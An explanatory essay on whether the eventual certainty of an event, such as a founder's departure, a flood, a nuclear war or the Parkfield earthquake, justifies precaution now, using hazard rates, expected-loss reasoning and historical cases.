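# When an event that will happen eventually justifies precaution now

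## The argument from "it will happen eventually" and what it leaves out

Some harmful events are certain to happen, but nobody knows when. The founder of a family firm will one day die or retire, a river will flood its plain again, and a geological fault will slip. People often argue that because such an event is certain, preparation should start now. This argument has some force against the complacent assumption that what hasn't happened yet never will. Whether it justifies the cost of preparing this year is a separate question, and engineers, economists and judges have worked out fairly exactly what else one needs to know to answer it.

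Stripped down, the argument runs:

1. The event will happen.
2. When it happens, it could do great harm.
3. So we should take precautions now.

A precaution here is a costly step that someone takes before an event, either to prevent it or to reduce the harm it does.

In *Nuclear war as a predictable surprise*, the political scientist Matthew Rendall (2022) makes this argument about nuclear war. He reasons that any event with a non-zero probability over a finite period is all but inevitable given long enough, which is right so long as the probability does not dwindle towards zero. Deterrence would have to work without fail for the rest of history, and good luck eventually runs out. But Rendall also mentions a case that shows why the bare argument is invalid. An asteroid big enough to destroy most life will hit the earth at some point unless someone stops it, yet humanity almost surely has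 thousands of years to deal with the problem. Both premises are true of asteroids, but they do not support the conclusion that precaution is justified now.

Rendall's case for urgency about nuclear weapons rests on his estimate that the yearly risk of nuclear war is closer to one in a hundred than to one in a million. War is inevitable in the long run at either rate, but only the higher rate makes it a pressing problem. It is therefore odd that he advises campaigners to stress the long-term inevitability and play down short-run probabilities. His reason is that much of the harm would fall on people not yet born, but inevitability is still the weaker part of his case.

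### The missing premises

To reach its conclusion the argument needs at least these further premises:

- The event has a real chance of happening within the decision window, the period over which a precaution that someone takes today would make a difference.
- If the event comes, harm follows, or follows often enough to matter.
- The precaution works.
- It costs less than the expected saving, which is the harm it would avert multiplied by the probability of that harm.
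- Waiting loses something: paying today does better than paying next year, or than paying when a warning sign appears.

The conclusion follows once we add the ordinary rule of choosing the option with the lowest expected loss. The original first premise is then almost unnecessary. A flood risk of 1% a year for thirty years would justify the same sandbags during those years whether it then vanished or continued forever. If an event is certain to happen eventually, protection that lasts long enough will one day be used, but that day may fall outside the period anyone is planning for.

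An American judge worked through most of these premises in a dispute over a barge. Hand (1947), in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co*, had to decide whether the owner of the *Anna C* should bear part of her loss. On 4 January 1944 she broke from her pier in New York harbour and struck a tanker, whose propeller holed her, and she sank with her cargo of flour. The bargee, the attendant whose job was to look after her, had left the evening before. Hand started from an eventual certainty, that there are occasions when every vessel will break from her moorings. He did not conclude that every vessel needs a man aboard at all times. The owner's duty, he wrote, depends on the probability that she breaks away (P), the gravity of the injury if she does (L) and the burden of adequate precautions (B), and the owner is liable if B is less than P times L. (The printed opinion has the sign the wrong way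 round, "B > PL", next to words that state the rule correctly.)

P in this formula depends on place and time. It rises when a storm threatens, and in a crowded harbour where tugs keep moving the barges. Hand therefore ruled only that the owner should have had a bargee aboard during the working hours of daylight, unless the man had an excuse for his absence. He left open whether anyone had to be aboard at night. He also found that a bargee would not have stopped the barge from breaking adrift, because the tug's people had checked the lines themselves and would have ignored his protests. But a bargee would have found the leak, and two tugs with pumps were close enough to keep the barge afloat. Because a bargee could have prevented only the sinking, Hand let the owner recover all of the collision damages but made it bear a third of the damages from the sinking.

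Learned Hand's formula doesn't account for when to buy a precaution. A barge owner who doesn't pay a bargee today can't buy today's protection tomorrow. The buyer of a sea wall or a succession plan, however, can pay this year or next. If the wall or plan costs less than it is expected to save, buying it is better than never buying it, but that doesn't show that one should buy it now.

### Rates, conditions and times

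The chance that an event happens now, given that it has not happened yet, is its hazard rate. NIST's *Assessing Product Reliability*, a handbook from the American standards institute, compares it to the reading on a car's speedometer, which holds for the present instant and may be different in the next. Units that have already failed drop out of the reckoning. In symbols,

h(t) = f(t) / (1 − F(t)),

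where F(t) is the probability that the event has happened by time t, and f(t) is the rate at which that probability is growing. Electropedia, the online vocabulary of the International Electrotechnical Commission, lists "force of mortality" as another name for the same quantity. For events that people plan for in years, a chance per year is handier: of all the firms whose founder is in post on 1 January, the share whose founder has gone by 31 December. The two versions nearly agree when the chance is small. A yearly chance of 5% corresponds to an instantaneous rate of about 5.1%.

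Hazard rates can rise, fall or stay level. Scott Alexander's Astral Codex Ten post *Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument* contrasts rising risks with level ones. The chance that an old ruler dies rises with every year, and the chance that a drug dose is toxic rises with every extra milligram. For a political party's overthrow of democracy, a sensible observer gives each term of office the same small chance until new evidence arrives. Alexander is defending people who warn early. If a doctor objects to 100 mg of an untested drug, then to 250 and then to 500, the patient's survival each time does not show that the warnings were foolish, and at 1,000 mg the patient dies. This seems right as a defence of warnings. The post's practical advice is to start from something like an actuarial table, but such a table lists only hazard rates, which are not enough to determine how much to spend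 on precautions.

Harm may also be conditional, meaning that it follows the event only if some further circumstance holds. A barge adrift in a bay, for example, injures nobody unless there are other vessels downstream. Specialists in disaster risk have long built this into their definitions, though they use different terms. *A gentle introduction to risk frameworks beyond forecasting* defines "hazard" as the destructive phenomenon itself, such as an earthquake, and disaster as what arises when a hazard meets exposure (people and buildings in its path) and vulnerability. This sense of "hazard" differs from a hazard rate, which is a probability.

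How long one can safely wait before taking a precaution depends largely on two lengths of time. Lead time is how long a precaution takes to become effective after someone orders it. Warning time is how long before the event a reliable sign of it appears. If the warning time is much longer than the lead time, one can wait for the sign and lose little, but if it is shorter, a precaution ordered when the sign appears will take effect too late.

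### Dikes and swine flu

On 1 February 1953 the sea flooded the south-west of the Netherlands. It killed more than 1,800 people, covered over 150,000 hectares, and caused an economic loss of 1.5 to 2 billion guilders. The government set up a commission of engineers, advised by a group of mathematicians in Amsterdam. Van Dantzig (1956) set out in *Economic Decision Problems for Flood Prevention* how to decide the height of the new dikes. Floods have no practical upper limit, so the sea will top any dike that stands long enough. "It will flood eventually" is true of both a four-metre dike and a ten-metre one, so it doesn't help anyone choose between them.

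Van Dantzig chose by cost. The principle, as TU Delft's *Economic Optimization* puts it for students, is to add the investment to the present value of the risk that remains and to look for the lowest total. If the dikes go up by X metres, the simplest version of that total is

I₀ + kX + p₀V·e^(−αX) / r.

Here I₀ is the fixed cost of starting work, and k is the cost of each metre. p₀ is the current yearly chance of a flood over the dikes, V is the value of everything behind them, and r is the interest rate. The constant α measures how quickly floods become rarer with height. As X increases, building costs rise and expected losses fall. The best height is where another centimetre would cost as much as it saves in expected losses.

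Several of the constants were poorly known, so van Dantzig also ran the calculation with the highest reasonable danger and the lowest reasonable building cost: a yearly flood chance of 0.38%, 10 billion guilders at stake, 42 million guilders a metre and an α of 2.6. With those figures, the expected loss was 38 million guilders a year, and one extra metre of dike would bring it below 3 million. Each year of delay therefore cost about 35 million guilders in expectation, nearly the price of the metre. Even if the true saving was only a fifth as large, the metre would have paid for itself in about six years, leaving aside the starting cost. No one can raise a dike between a storm forecast and the storm, either. Every premise missing from the argument therefore holds here. Van Dantzig estimated that a height of roughly 6 metres would be sufficient, while the existing dikes could fail at 4.25.

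CPB, the Dutch government's bureau for economic policy analysis, later called his solution incomplete and wrong, arguing that decisions should be based on the expected yearly loss rather than the probability of a flood. This changes the rule for choosing dike heights but not the case for building dikes. *Economically efficient flood protection standards for the Netherlands* lists the legal standards that grew out of this work. All of them allowed some chance of flooding, from 1 in 1,250 a year along the upper rivers to 1 in 10,000 in the most crowded western areas.

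The argument is weaker in the case of the American swine flu campaign of 1976. After an outbreak at a military base late that winter, President Gerald Ford announced a plan to vaccinate the whole country. By the end of the year, 40 million of some 200 million Americans had been vaccinated, no pandemic had appeared, and the credibility of public health had suffered, according to *Swine flu of 1976* (2009), an interview with Harvey Fineberg, who had studied the episode. The absence of a pandemic does not by itself show that the decision was bad, just as a year without a fire does not show that fire insurance was a waste. But the campaign combined making the vaccine with injecting it, and these precautions have different lead times. Expecting that some pandemic will come eventually is no reason to inject people before the virus turns up again.

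The Harvard Crimson, the university's student newspaper, made this objection in 1977. It argued that manufacturing enough vaccine for everyone may have made sense, as did offering it to the elderly and the chronically ill, but that healthy people should have been vaccinated only if swine flu reappeared. Even a violent epidemic takes some weeks to spread, it said, and surveillance would have detected one almost at once. The injections also caused several hundred cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that can paralyse. The newspaper was probably too confident that a few weeks would be enough, since a campaign that had reached a fifth of the population by the end of 1976 might not have reached the rest in time. But both sides agreed that pandemics come eventually, so the case for vaccinating everyone at once depended on showing that there would be too little time to do it after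 the virus reappeared.

### Three possible verdicts

Someone who has checked the premises can act now, set a trigger, or wait. Setting a trigger means choosing in advance an observable sign that will prompt a planned precaution. Waiting means spending nothing and committing to nothing for now, while staying free to reconsider. The same event can justify different decisions about different precautions. The Crimson held that the right course in 1976 was to manufacture the vaccine immediately but inject healthy people only if a trigger was met.

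A flaw in the argument for acting now does not justify waiting, which needs its own argument. Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* describes the opposite mistake of concluding that things will be fine because nobody knows how they will go. Rendall cites survey research from the 1980s in which people made a subtler version of this mistake, treating an event with no known date as though it were far off. When researchers asked Americans why they had not named nuclear war as the country's most important danger, the most common answer was that it was something to worry about for the distant future.

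### A founder and a succession plan

An invented firm makes it possible to put numbers on all this. Its ageing founder holds all authority, and she will leave her post one day, through death, illness or choice. Suppose that:

- the chance that the post falls vacant is 5% in each year, given that she still holds it when the year begins;
- a vacancy costs the firm 50 million if the board splits over a successor, and nothing if the board agrees;
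- a succession plan costs 2 million, once, and removes that loss;
- the discount rate is 5% a year, so that a loss of 105 next year weighs as much as a loss of 100 today.

The example favors the plan by assuming that it works perfectly and never goes out of date. The constant 5% is also a simplification, since a real founder's chance of leaving would climb with age. The example leaves out how long the plan takes to draw up, whether her health would give the directors any notice and, most importantly, how likely they are to split. A board of rival heirs would probably be more likely to split than a board of old allies, even though both would face the same 5% chance, the same bill for 2 million and the same certainty that the founder will go one day.

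## Turning "eventually" into a probability for the years that matter

The directors of the invented firm estimate a 5% chance that their founder leaves in any one year. A succession plan should protect them for longer than a year, so they also need the chance that she leaves within, say, ten years. Multiplying 5% by ten gives 50%, which is too high because the 5% applies to each later year only if she is still in post when it begins.

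It is easier to work with the chance that the event has not happened yet. Over a short stretch of time dt, that chance shrinks by the fraction h(t)·dt, where h(t) is the hazard rate. The chance of getting through many such stretches is therefore a product of many factors, each of the form 1 − h(t)·dt. Logarithms turn the product into a sum, and the logarithm of 1 − x is very nearly −x when x is small. So the probability that the event has happened by time t is

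F(t) = 1 − exp(−H(t)), where H(t) = ∫₀ᵗ h(s) ds.

H(t) is the summed hazard, which is all the hazard between now and t added together. At a constant rate of 5%, ten years bring a summed hazard of 0.5, and 1 − e^(−0.5) is 39%. (Taking the 5% strictly as a chance per year gives 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40%.)

An ageing founder's rate would climb. If it starts at 5% and grows continuously at 10% a year, the summed hazard over ten years is 0.05 × (e − 1)/0.1, or 0.86, and the chance that she has gone by then is about 58%. Both founders have the same rate this year. Directors who assumed the rate would stay at 5% would understate the ageing founder's ten-year chance by about 18 percentage points.

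At a constant rate the summed hazard is just the rate multiplied by the number of years, so it passes any level one cares to name if one waits long enough:

| Rate per year | Chance within 10 years | Years until even odds | Years until 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 39% | 14 | 92 |
| 1% | 9.5% | 69 | 460 |
| 0.1% | 1% | 690 | 4,600 |
| 1 in 100 million | 0.00001% | 69 million | 460 million |

The bottom row roughly matches the yearly chance of an extinction-level asteroid strike given by the engineer Martin Hellman in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*. Knowing only that an event is certain in the long run doesn't rule out any row of this table.

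### When the event may never come

All four rows assume a constant rate. Suppose instead that the rate starts at 1% a year and decays at 2% a year, so that h(t) = 0.01·e^(−0.02t). Although the rate never reaches zero, the summed hazard over all time is 0.01/0.02 = 0.5. The probability that the event ever happens is therefore 39%, the same as the founder's ten-year figure, and the probability that it never happens is 61%.

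An event is certain to happen eventually only if its hazard, summed year by year, grows without limit. A hazard that falls slowly enough still meets this condition. If the chance is 1% in the first year, half of 1% in the second, a third of 1% in the third and so on, the sum has no upper bound and the event is certain, even though the yearly chance approaches zero. But the probability that it has happened reaches 50% only after about 10³⁰ years, while the universe is around 10¹⁰ years old.

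*The Probability of Nuclear War* (Avenhaus, Fichtner and colleagues, 1989) derives the same condition for a yearly risk that people are trying to reduce. If they cut the risk by a constant proportion every year, the probability that war ever happens stays below 1, whatever the starting risk. If the cuts shrink at a constant rate, that probability goes to 1. For example, if the risk starts at 1% a year and people cut it by 20%, then 16%, then 12.8%, with each cut four-fifths the size of the last, the yearly risk settles at about 0.35%. War is eventually certain at a constant yearly risk of that size.

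The distinction matters little for a precaution that lasts a limited time, such as the sandbags bought against thirty years of flood risk. Over the next twenty years, a constant rate of 1% a year gives a probability of 18%, and the rate that decays at 2% a year gives 15%.

### Snow's certainty and Hellman's revolver

C. P. Snow, a British novelist who had trained as a scientist and spent twenty years as an official, gave a famous version of the argument from eventual certainty in his 1960 speech *The Moral Un-Neutrality of Science*. He said scientists know, "with the certainty of statistical truth", that if enough states make enough nuclear weapons, some will blow up through accident, folly or madness. That claim has no date, but later in the speech he predicted that "within, at the most, ten years, some of those bombs are going off."

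Snow's ten-year forecast assumed that there would be no agreement to stop nuclear tests, that the American–Soviet arms race would accelerate, and that other countries would join in, so that China and several more states would have bombs within six years. He also needed a yearly probability of an explosion, but he didn't give one. It would have to be about 37% for a 99% chance of an explosion within ten years, or 6.7% for an even chance. Statistics may support the claim that enough bombs will eventually produce an accident, but they don't yield either of these numbers.

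People who retell Snow's forecast tend to make it stronger. The Strategist's *Is nuclear war inevitable?* (2022), an article on an Australian policy institute's website, says Snow concluded that nuclear war within a decade was "a mathematical certainty". He didn't use that phrase in the speech, and he spoke of bombs going off, which is a much broader event than war. Mueller (2010), in *Atomic Obsession*, lists the ten-year certainty among nuclear alarms that came to nothing, without naming Snow or mentioning his conditions. Those conditions weren't met. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop testing except underground, and by 1970 China had the bomb but the several other states in the forecast did not. So the decade without an explosion doesn't strictly refute Snow, but it does count against his confidence that the arms race would either stop by treaty or grow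 out of control.

Mueller's list also includes a scientist who warned in 1974 that a nuclear explosion would kill a lot of people once every four or five years. That forecast failed too, but it included a rate, so anyone could check it. If such explosions happened once every five years on average, the chance of none between 1974 and Mueller's book would have been less than one in a thousand.

Snow asked his audience to choose between a test agreement, which carried some risk, and an arms race, which he thought was certain to end in disaster. "Between a risk and a certainty, a sane man does not hesitate," he said. Without a rate to support the ten-year figure, though, the choice is between two risks, whose sizes have to be compared over the same ten years.

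The phrase "mathematical certainty" appears in Hellman's 1985 paper *On the Inevitability and Prevention of Nuclear War*. Hellman, a Stanford professor known for his work on cryptography, modelled the world as being in one of two states, armed defence or global war. Before 1945 the world could move from either state to the other, as it did in 1914 and 1918. He argued that, with nuclear weapons, we should assume the world cannot return from global war. He compared living with this risk to playing Russian roulette. With one bullet in six chambers and the cylinder spun before each pull, the chance of being shot within n pulls is 1 − (5/6)ⁿ, which is 66.5% after six pulls and 97.4% after twenty.

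So far Hellman's argument is the same as the table above, with a much higher rate. But he also claimed that death is certain however small the chance at each pull, even if the chance varies with time. That is wrong as stated, because the rate that decays at 2% a year is always above zero and still leaves a 61% chance of surviving forever. His conclusion holds only if the risk stays above some fixed floor, or at least falls very slowly.

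In a popular version of the argument, *Nuclear War*, Hellman considered Russian roulette with a 600-chamber revolver. A player would expect to last a hundred times as long as with six chambers but would still die eventually, so Hellman concluded that halving the world's arsenals would not make nuclear war any less inevitable. This is mathematically sound if the risk stays constant, but as advice about precautions it ignores most of what they can achieve, because making a disaster a hundred times rarer is worth a great deal to everyone who lives in the meantime.

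Hellman's later chapter is much more careful. He uses the phrase "the probability of a nuclear war" only for a specific period. He estimates that the risk is about 1% a year, and points out that at this rate a child born today is more likely than not to experience a nuclear war over a life of some eighty-five years. (The chance is 57%.) At the asteroid's rate, the chance over the same lifetime would be less than one in a million. He admits that the risk has varied enormously, and that the worst month of the Cuban missile crisis in 1962 probably accounted for more than a tenth of all the risk since 1955. He uses a constant rate because nobody knows when the next such month will come. In an article for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, he estimates only the next year's risk, arguing that major events will change it over longer periods.

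The Strategist's article objects that human choices change the odds. It argues that coin flips are a bad model because each flip leaves the odds of the next one unchanged, whereas nuclear war was less likely in 1963 precisely because it had been so likely in 1962. The article quotes Richard Garwin, who designed the first hydrogen bomb, as saying that if the risk is 1% this year, and each year's risk is 80% of the last, the probability for all time is only 5%. The arithmetic is right, since 0.01/(1 − 0.8) is 0.05. (The article gets another sum wrong. A 1% chance every forty years comes to 87% after 8,000 years, not the 99% it gives, which would take over 18,000 years.) The same reasoning applies if the risk halves every year. The article says campaigners for abolition object that the risk would still never reach zero, which is true, but from a start of 1% the total for all time would be about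 2%.

Rendall replies that it doesn't matter that the risk is partly under our control, because pandemics are too and we can't avoid them forever. He seems right that some influence over the risk is not enough. The formula already allows the rate to depend on anything, including what frightened statesmen learned last year. To keep the event from being certain to happen eventually, they must keep lowering the rate indefinitely. On Garwin's schedule, the yearly risk would have to fall to about one in seven million after fifty years, and it is hard to think of any political effort that has improved that fast for so long. Over the next twenty years, a constant yearly risk of 1% gives an 18% chance of the event, while Garwin's schedule gives 5%. The two figures differ because they assume different things about what governments will do soon, and evidence can bear on that.

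### Where the yearly rate comes from

Most estimates of a yearly rate begin with a base rate, which is how often such events have happened in a set of comparable cases, called the reference class. The base rate is easy to estimate when there are many cases. Rendall mentions a city with ten murders a year. If the murders are independent and nothing drastic changes, the chance of a year without any is e^(−10), or about one in 22,000.

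But every event belongs to many classes. The founder is a woman of a certain age, the head of a family firm, a person with a certain medical history and an executive in a certain industry, and each group leaves its posts at a different rate. The members of a narrower class resemble her more closely, but there are fewer of them, so the rate is less reliable. If the class is so narrow that she is its only member, there is no rate to use.

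For nuclear war, different reference classes give very different estimates. According to Rendall, wars between great powers have averaged about two a century in the modern era. A rate of 2% a year gives a 33% chance of such a war in the next twenty years. But there have been no such wars in the years when both superpowers had large nuclear arsenals. Rendall notes that many people think nuclear weapons have made great-power war rarer, but also that its absence since 1945 could be chance. Whether the earlier centuries belong in the class depends on which explanation is right, and counting cases won't settle that. The 2% rate also covers all great-power wars, which need not turn nuclear.

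How one defines the event can matter as much as the class. Rethink Priorities' *How likely is a nuclear exchange between the US and Russia?* combines the historical record with the views of experts and forecasters to estimate a yearly probability of about 1.1% for nuclear war of any kind and 0.38% for one between the United States and Russia. Over twenty years, the probabilities are about 20% and 7%. A government stocking shelters against a Russian attack should use the lower figure, while one storing grain in case smoke from a distant nuclear war blocks sunlight has more reason to use the higher. Where two rates both seem defensible, a government can test the decision with each. If the precaution is worth its cost at 7%, the government doesn't have to show that the probability is as high as 20%.

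### When nothing has happened yet

Hellman dates the era of nuclear deterrence from 1955 and counts sixty-six years without a nuclear war. This gives a crude base rate of 0% per year, but nobody believes the risk is zero.

A rule due to the French mathematician Laplace avoids the zero. Suppose that beforehand every yearly chance from 0% to 100% is equally plausible. Then after s events in n years, the chance of an event next year is

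(s + 1)/(n + 2).

With no events in sixty-six years, the rule gives 1/68, or about 1.5%. Its weak point is the opening assumption, under which a yearly chance of 90% is as plausible as one of 1%. With no record, the rule gives 1/2. For a three-year-old firm that has never had a fire, it gives a one in five chance of a fire next year, which is absurd. Counting the same three years as thirty-six months raises the figure to about 24%. With a long record these problems nearly disappear, and sixty-six years counted in months still give 1.5%.

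Compounding Laplace's annual figure over a longer period overstates the probability. Over twenty years it gives 26%, whereas the rule itself gives 20/87, or 23%, because each further year without the event would lower the estimate for the next.

The rule of three instead gives an upper limit on the yearly rate, above which the quiet record would be surprising. If the yearly chance is p, the chance of n quiet years is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving gives p of roughly 3/n, since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. For sixty-six years the limit is about 4.5%, and a higher rate would have produced such a record less than one time in twenty. Over the next twenty years, a yearly rate of 4.5% corresponds to a 60% chance of war. Every lower rate fits the record at least as well, so the record alone is consistent with any chance from almost zero to 60%.

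A better estimate needs evidence other than the absence of the event. Hellman's chapter recommends looking at how far past incidents went towards disaster before stopping, and uses Concorde, the supersonic airliner, as an example. Concorde had no fatal accidents before July 2000. The crash that month took four steps: a tyre burst after hitting debris, the burst tyre ruptured a fuel tank, the leaking fuel caught fire, and the fire brought the aircraft down. Concorde's tyres had been failing ten to a hundred times as often as those of subsonic airliners, and more than a tenth of the failures had penetrated a tank. Analysts could have taken rates for the first two steps from this record and rates for the other two from other aircraft, then multiplied all four together to estimate the risk of such a crash.

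The method is sound, but Hellman chose this chain after the crash. An analyst in 1999 would have had to list many others, including some that looked alarming but never brought down an aircraft. Borrowing steps from other cases also means choosing a reference class again. In the nuclear case, some of the inputs rest on very little evidence. In 1999 a British general in Kosovo refused an American general's order because he feared it might lead to fighting with Russian troops. Hellman suggests 50% as a rough first estimate of the chance that the British general would have obeyed, based on a sample of two officers, one of whom thought the order worth the risk. He asks only for an answer correct to within a factor of ten or a hundred, which is enough to distinguish the risk of nuclear war from that of an asteroid strike but not enough to choose between most policies.

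Laplace's rule gives 1.5%, Rethink Priorities 1.1% and Hellman about 1%, but the agreement among these published figures adds only limited support because all three draw on largely the same quiet decades.

### One trip or forty thousand

People often judge a repeated risk by a single exposure, which can look negligible. In *Accident Probabilities and Seat Belt Usage* (1978), the psychologists Paul Slovic, Baruch Fischhoff and Sarah Lichtenstein suggested that this was why so many American drivers didn't wear seat belts. About one car trip in 3.5 million ended in a death, and about one in 100,000 ended in a disabling injury. But a person makes around 40,000 trips over fifty years of driving. Summed over those trips, the hazards are 0.011 for death and 0.4 for disabling injury, which give lifetime probabilities of about 1% and 33%.

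Some people in the study saw the odds for one trip, and others saw the odds for a lifetime. Those who saw the lifetime odds favoured seat belts more. But the difference was in what people said, and a driver impressed by a figure may forget it by the next morning.

*Broad Bracketing for Low Probability Events* (2020), by Shereen Chaudhry, Michael Hand and Howard Kunreuther, reports six insurance experiments that came closer to a real choice, because participants' payments depended on what they chose. Some participants saw the chance of a loss in a single period and others saw the cumulative chance over a longer one. A 1% yearly chance of a flood, for example, is a 26% chance of at least one flood over thirty years. The longer horizon led more people to insure, and the effect lasted when they decided repeatedly and saw the outcome each time. But people were also less sensitive to the size of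 the probability with longer horizons. A long horizon may therefore persuade people to insure without making them much better at telling a serious risk from a slight one.

People don't always act on a high lifetime probability. Rendall cites two online surveys from 2018 in which Americans put their lifetime chance of being affected by a nuclear attack at close to 50%. For someone with fifty years left, that is about 1.4% a year, not far from the specialists' estimates. In the 1980s, researchers in New Hampshire found that 44% of their students thought the chance of nuclear war before 2000 was at least 50%. Yet surveys in that decade found that few Americans gave the subject much thought.

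The longer horizon is no more correct than the shorter one, since both contain the same information. Mistakes come from mixing the two, for instance by comparing a thirty-year chance of flooding with one year's premium instead of thirty. The same applies to seat belts. If fastening one takes five seconds, a driver spends about fifty-six hours doing it over 40,000 trips, and he should weigh those hours against how much the belt reduces the 1% and 33% risks.

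## Whether a long wait makes the event more likely

After a long quiet spell, some people say that the event is overdue, so precaution is more urgent than ever. Others say that the danger can't be very great if the event hasn't happened in so long. Either view can be right, depending on how the hazard rate changes over time and how much is known about it.

If the rate is constant and known, the quiet spell makes no difference. Write λ for the rate. The chance of getting through s years is e^(−λs), so for someone who has already got through s years, the chance of getting through another t is

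e^(−λ(s+t)) / e^(−λs) = e^(−λt),

and s has dropped out. Mathematicians call a wait of this kind memoryless, and in continuous time a constant rate is the only one that produces it. The founder whose rate stays at 5% has the same 39% chance of leaving within ten years on the day she takes the post as she has thirty years later, if she is still there. To think otherwise is the gambler's fallacy, the belief that black becomes more likely at roulette after a run of reds.

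Calling an event overdue makes sense when its rate rises with time. For that to happen, something has to increase, such as wear in a machine, a founder's age or strain in a fault. The ageing founder, for example, had a 58% chance of leaving within ten years. If she is still there after ten years, her chance of leaving in the next ten is 90%.

### When nobody knows the rate

If the rate is unknown, the quiet spell is evidence about it. Suppose that the directors give even odds to two constant rates, 10% a year and 0.1% a year. Their estimate for the coming year is the average, about 5%. Thirty years then pass without the event. The chance of such a record was e^(−3), or 5%, at the high rate and 97% at the low one. By Bayes' rule the odds shift in the same proportion, to more than nineteen to one in favour of the low rate, which leaves a probability of 4.9% on the high one. The new estimate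 is

0.049 × 10% + 0.951 × 0.1% ≈ 0.6%.

(The estimate is 0.5% if the two rates are strictly chances per year.) The true rate has not changed, since it was either 10% or 0.1% all along. The directors have learned which is more plausible. Most of the remaining 0.6% comes from the small chance that the high rate is the true one.

How far the estimate falls depends on the rates the directors thought possible at the start. If they had thought 10% and 5% equally likely, thirty quiet years would have lowered their estimate only from 7.5% to 5.9%.

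Wear and ignorance can also occur together. Fox (1966), in *Adaptive Age Replacement*, a study for the RAND Corporation, considered a part that becomes more likely to fail as it ages, but whose owner doesn't know how fast it wears. Averaged over the owner's uncertainty, the failure rate at age x is

kcx^(k−1) / (b + x^k).

Here k, which is greater than 1, measures how steeply wear sets in, and b and c describe the owner's beliefs about how fast the part wears. The failure rate rises at first, but it later falls even though the part is certainly still ageing, because a part that has lasted so long probably wears slowly. With k = 2, b = 100 and c = 1, the rate peaks at 10% a year when the part is ten years old and falls to 6% by the time it is thirty.

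### Disasters that leave no witnesses

The fall from 5% to 0.6% assumes that people would have been around to record the event if it had happened. But if the event would kill every observer, anyone who looks back will see a record without one, whether the rate was 10% or 0.1%. According to this objection, the thirty years without the event are no evidence about its rate, and the estimate should stay at 5%. Philosophers call this gap in the record an anthropic shadow.

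In the usual reply, a firing squad of fifty marksmen shoots at a prisoner and every one of them misses. He could never have observed his own death, but he should still suspect that they meant to miss, because he was far more likely to survive if that was their intention. Similarly, people who were alive thirty years ago could have said in advance that they had a 5% chance of surviving until now at the high rate and a 97% chance at the low one. They have survived, so it seems right that they, at least, can update towards the low rate in the ordinary way.

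The objection is harder to answer for people born since, especially if many planets are inhabited. With enough planets, some observers survive at either rate, and all of them have quiet records. Someone who reasons as though he were drawn at random from the observers who exist then learns nothing from his own record. Someone who thinks his existence is more likely where there are more observers still makes the full update toward the low rate, because that rate leaves over nineteen times as many survivors. Philosophers still disagree about which rule to use, and each has strange consequences in other cases.

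The dispute matters little for most events. A founder's departure, for example, doesn't remove any of the people who would record it. A nuclear war might remove half of the people who would record it, but even under the rule most favourable to the objection, the estimate in the directors' example would then be about 1% after thirty quiet years instead of 0.6%.

### The Parkfield forecast

Seismologists publicly tested "overdue" reasoning at Parkfield, a small settlement on the San Andreas fault in central California. Earthquakes of about magnitude 6 had struck there in 1857, 1881, 1901, 1922, 1934 and 1966, at an average interval of just under 22 years. Bakun and Lindh (1985), in *The Parkfield, California, Earthquake Prediction Experiment*, explained this regularity by the steady build-up of stress. In their model, the movement of the plates loads the fault at 2.8 centimetres a year. When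 the stress reaches the strength of the fault, the two sides slip by about 60 centimetres, and it takes a little over 21 years to build up that much again. A disturbance might set off an earthquake early, but none can be late, because the fault must fail once the stress reaches its strength.

The 1934 earthquake didn't fit, because it came 12 years after the previous one and 32 years before the next. Bakun and Lindh treated it as an early one, noting that the 44 years from 1922 to 1966 were twice the average interval. They left its date out of the calculation but kept its place in the sequence. The other five dates lie very close to a straight line. Extended by one more earthquake, the line reaches January 1988, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.2 years either side. Bakun and Lindh therefore expected the next earthquake before 1993. According to the US Geological Survey (USGS), a national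 council for evaluating earthquake predictions had already endorsed the method in 1984.

People remembered the 95% figure, but Bakun and Lindh were much less confident in a note at the end of the paper. They warned there that, with so few data, the significance of the 95% interval was "extremely limited". A separate analysis gave a probability of 67% by the spring of 1993. They also calculated that a constant rate would give 31%. (An average of one earthquake every 22 years gives 30% over exactly eight years.)

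The forecast window at Parkfield closed without an earthquake. LibreTexts' *Forecasts Instead of Predictions (The Parkfield Experiment)* compares the forecast to a man waiting for a bus that is due at noon and doesn't come. He is right to expect the bus more with every minute if he knows the timetable, but if he has only inferred one from a few earlier buses, he should begin to doubt that it exists.

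How much someone waiting for a bus should doubt the timetable depends on how strongly it predicted that a bus would have come by now. The same is true of a model that predicts when an earthquake will recur. If the model gave a 95% chance of an earthquake by 1993, the chance of no earthquake by then was 5% under the model and 69% under a constant rate. The absence of an earthquake therefore favours the constant rate by about fourteen to one. If the model gave only a 67% chance, the absence favours the constant rate by only about two to one.

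The earthquake came on 28 September 2004, thirty-eight years after the last and the longest interval on record.

### What went wrong with the 95%

*The Parkfield prediction fallacy* (Savage, 1993) criticised the forecast when its window closed. The 95% interval ran from late 1982 to early 1993, with 2.5% of the probability beyond each end. But by 1985 it was already known that the earthquake had not happened in the early part of that interval or before it, so Savage thought a one-sided interval, with the whole 5% on the late side, would have been more appropriate. That interval ended in October 1991, so the forecast had arguably failed more than a year before the window closed.

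Savage's larger complaint was about how the forecasters handled the 1934 earthquake, which didn't fit their pattern. He argued that they had ignored less contrived explanations of the record, including any that kept all six earthquakes. Running the same regression on all six dates gives 1983, plus or minus 17 years. That range ends in about 2000, before the 2004 earthquake, and is too wide to count as a precise prediction. The forecast was precise almost entirely because it left out the 1934 date.

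Steven Ward, a seismologist at Santa Cruz, told reporters that a record of fewer than about ten events tends to look more periodic than it really is. He put the chance of an earthquake between 1985 and the end of 1992 at 32% (Los Angeles Times, 1993), which is practically the same as the chance at a constant rate.

In *The 2004 Parkfield Earthquake, the 1985 Prediction, and Characteristic Earthquakes*, Jackson and Kagan (2006) did not count the late earthquake as a success for the forecast. They judged that it differed in character from the predicted one and that a simple null hypothesis, with no regular cycle, would have led people to expect it anyway. At a constant rate of one earthquake every 22 years, about one wait in six lasts 38 years or longer. A smaller shock came seventeen minutes before each of the 1934 and 1966 earthquakes, and both earthquakes broke the fault from north-west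 to south-east. According to CISN, California's seismic network, the 2004 earthquake had no such foreshock and broke the fault in the opposite direction.

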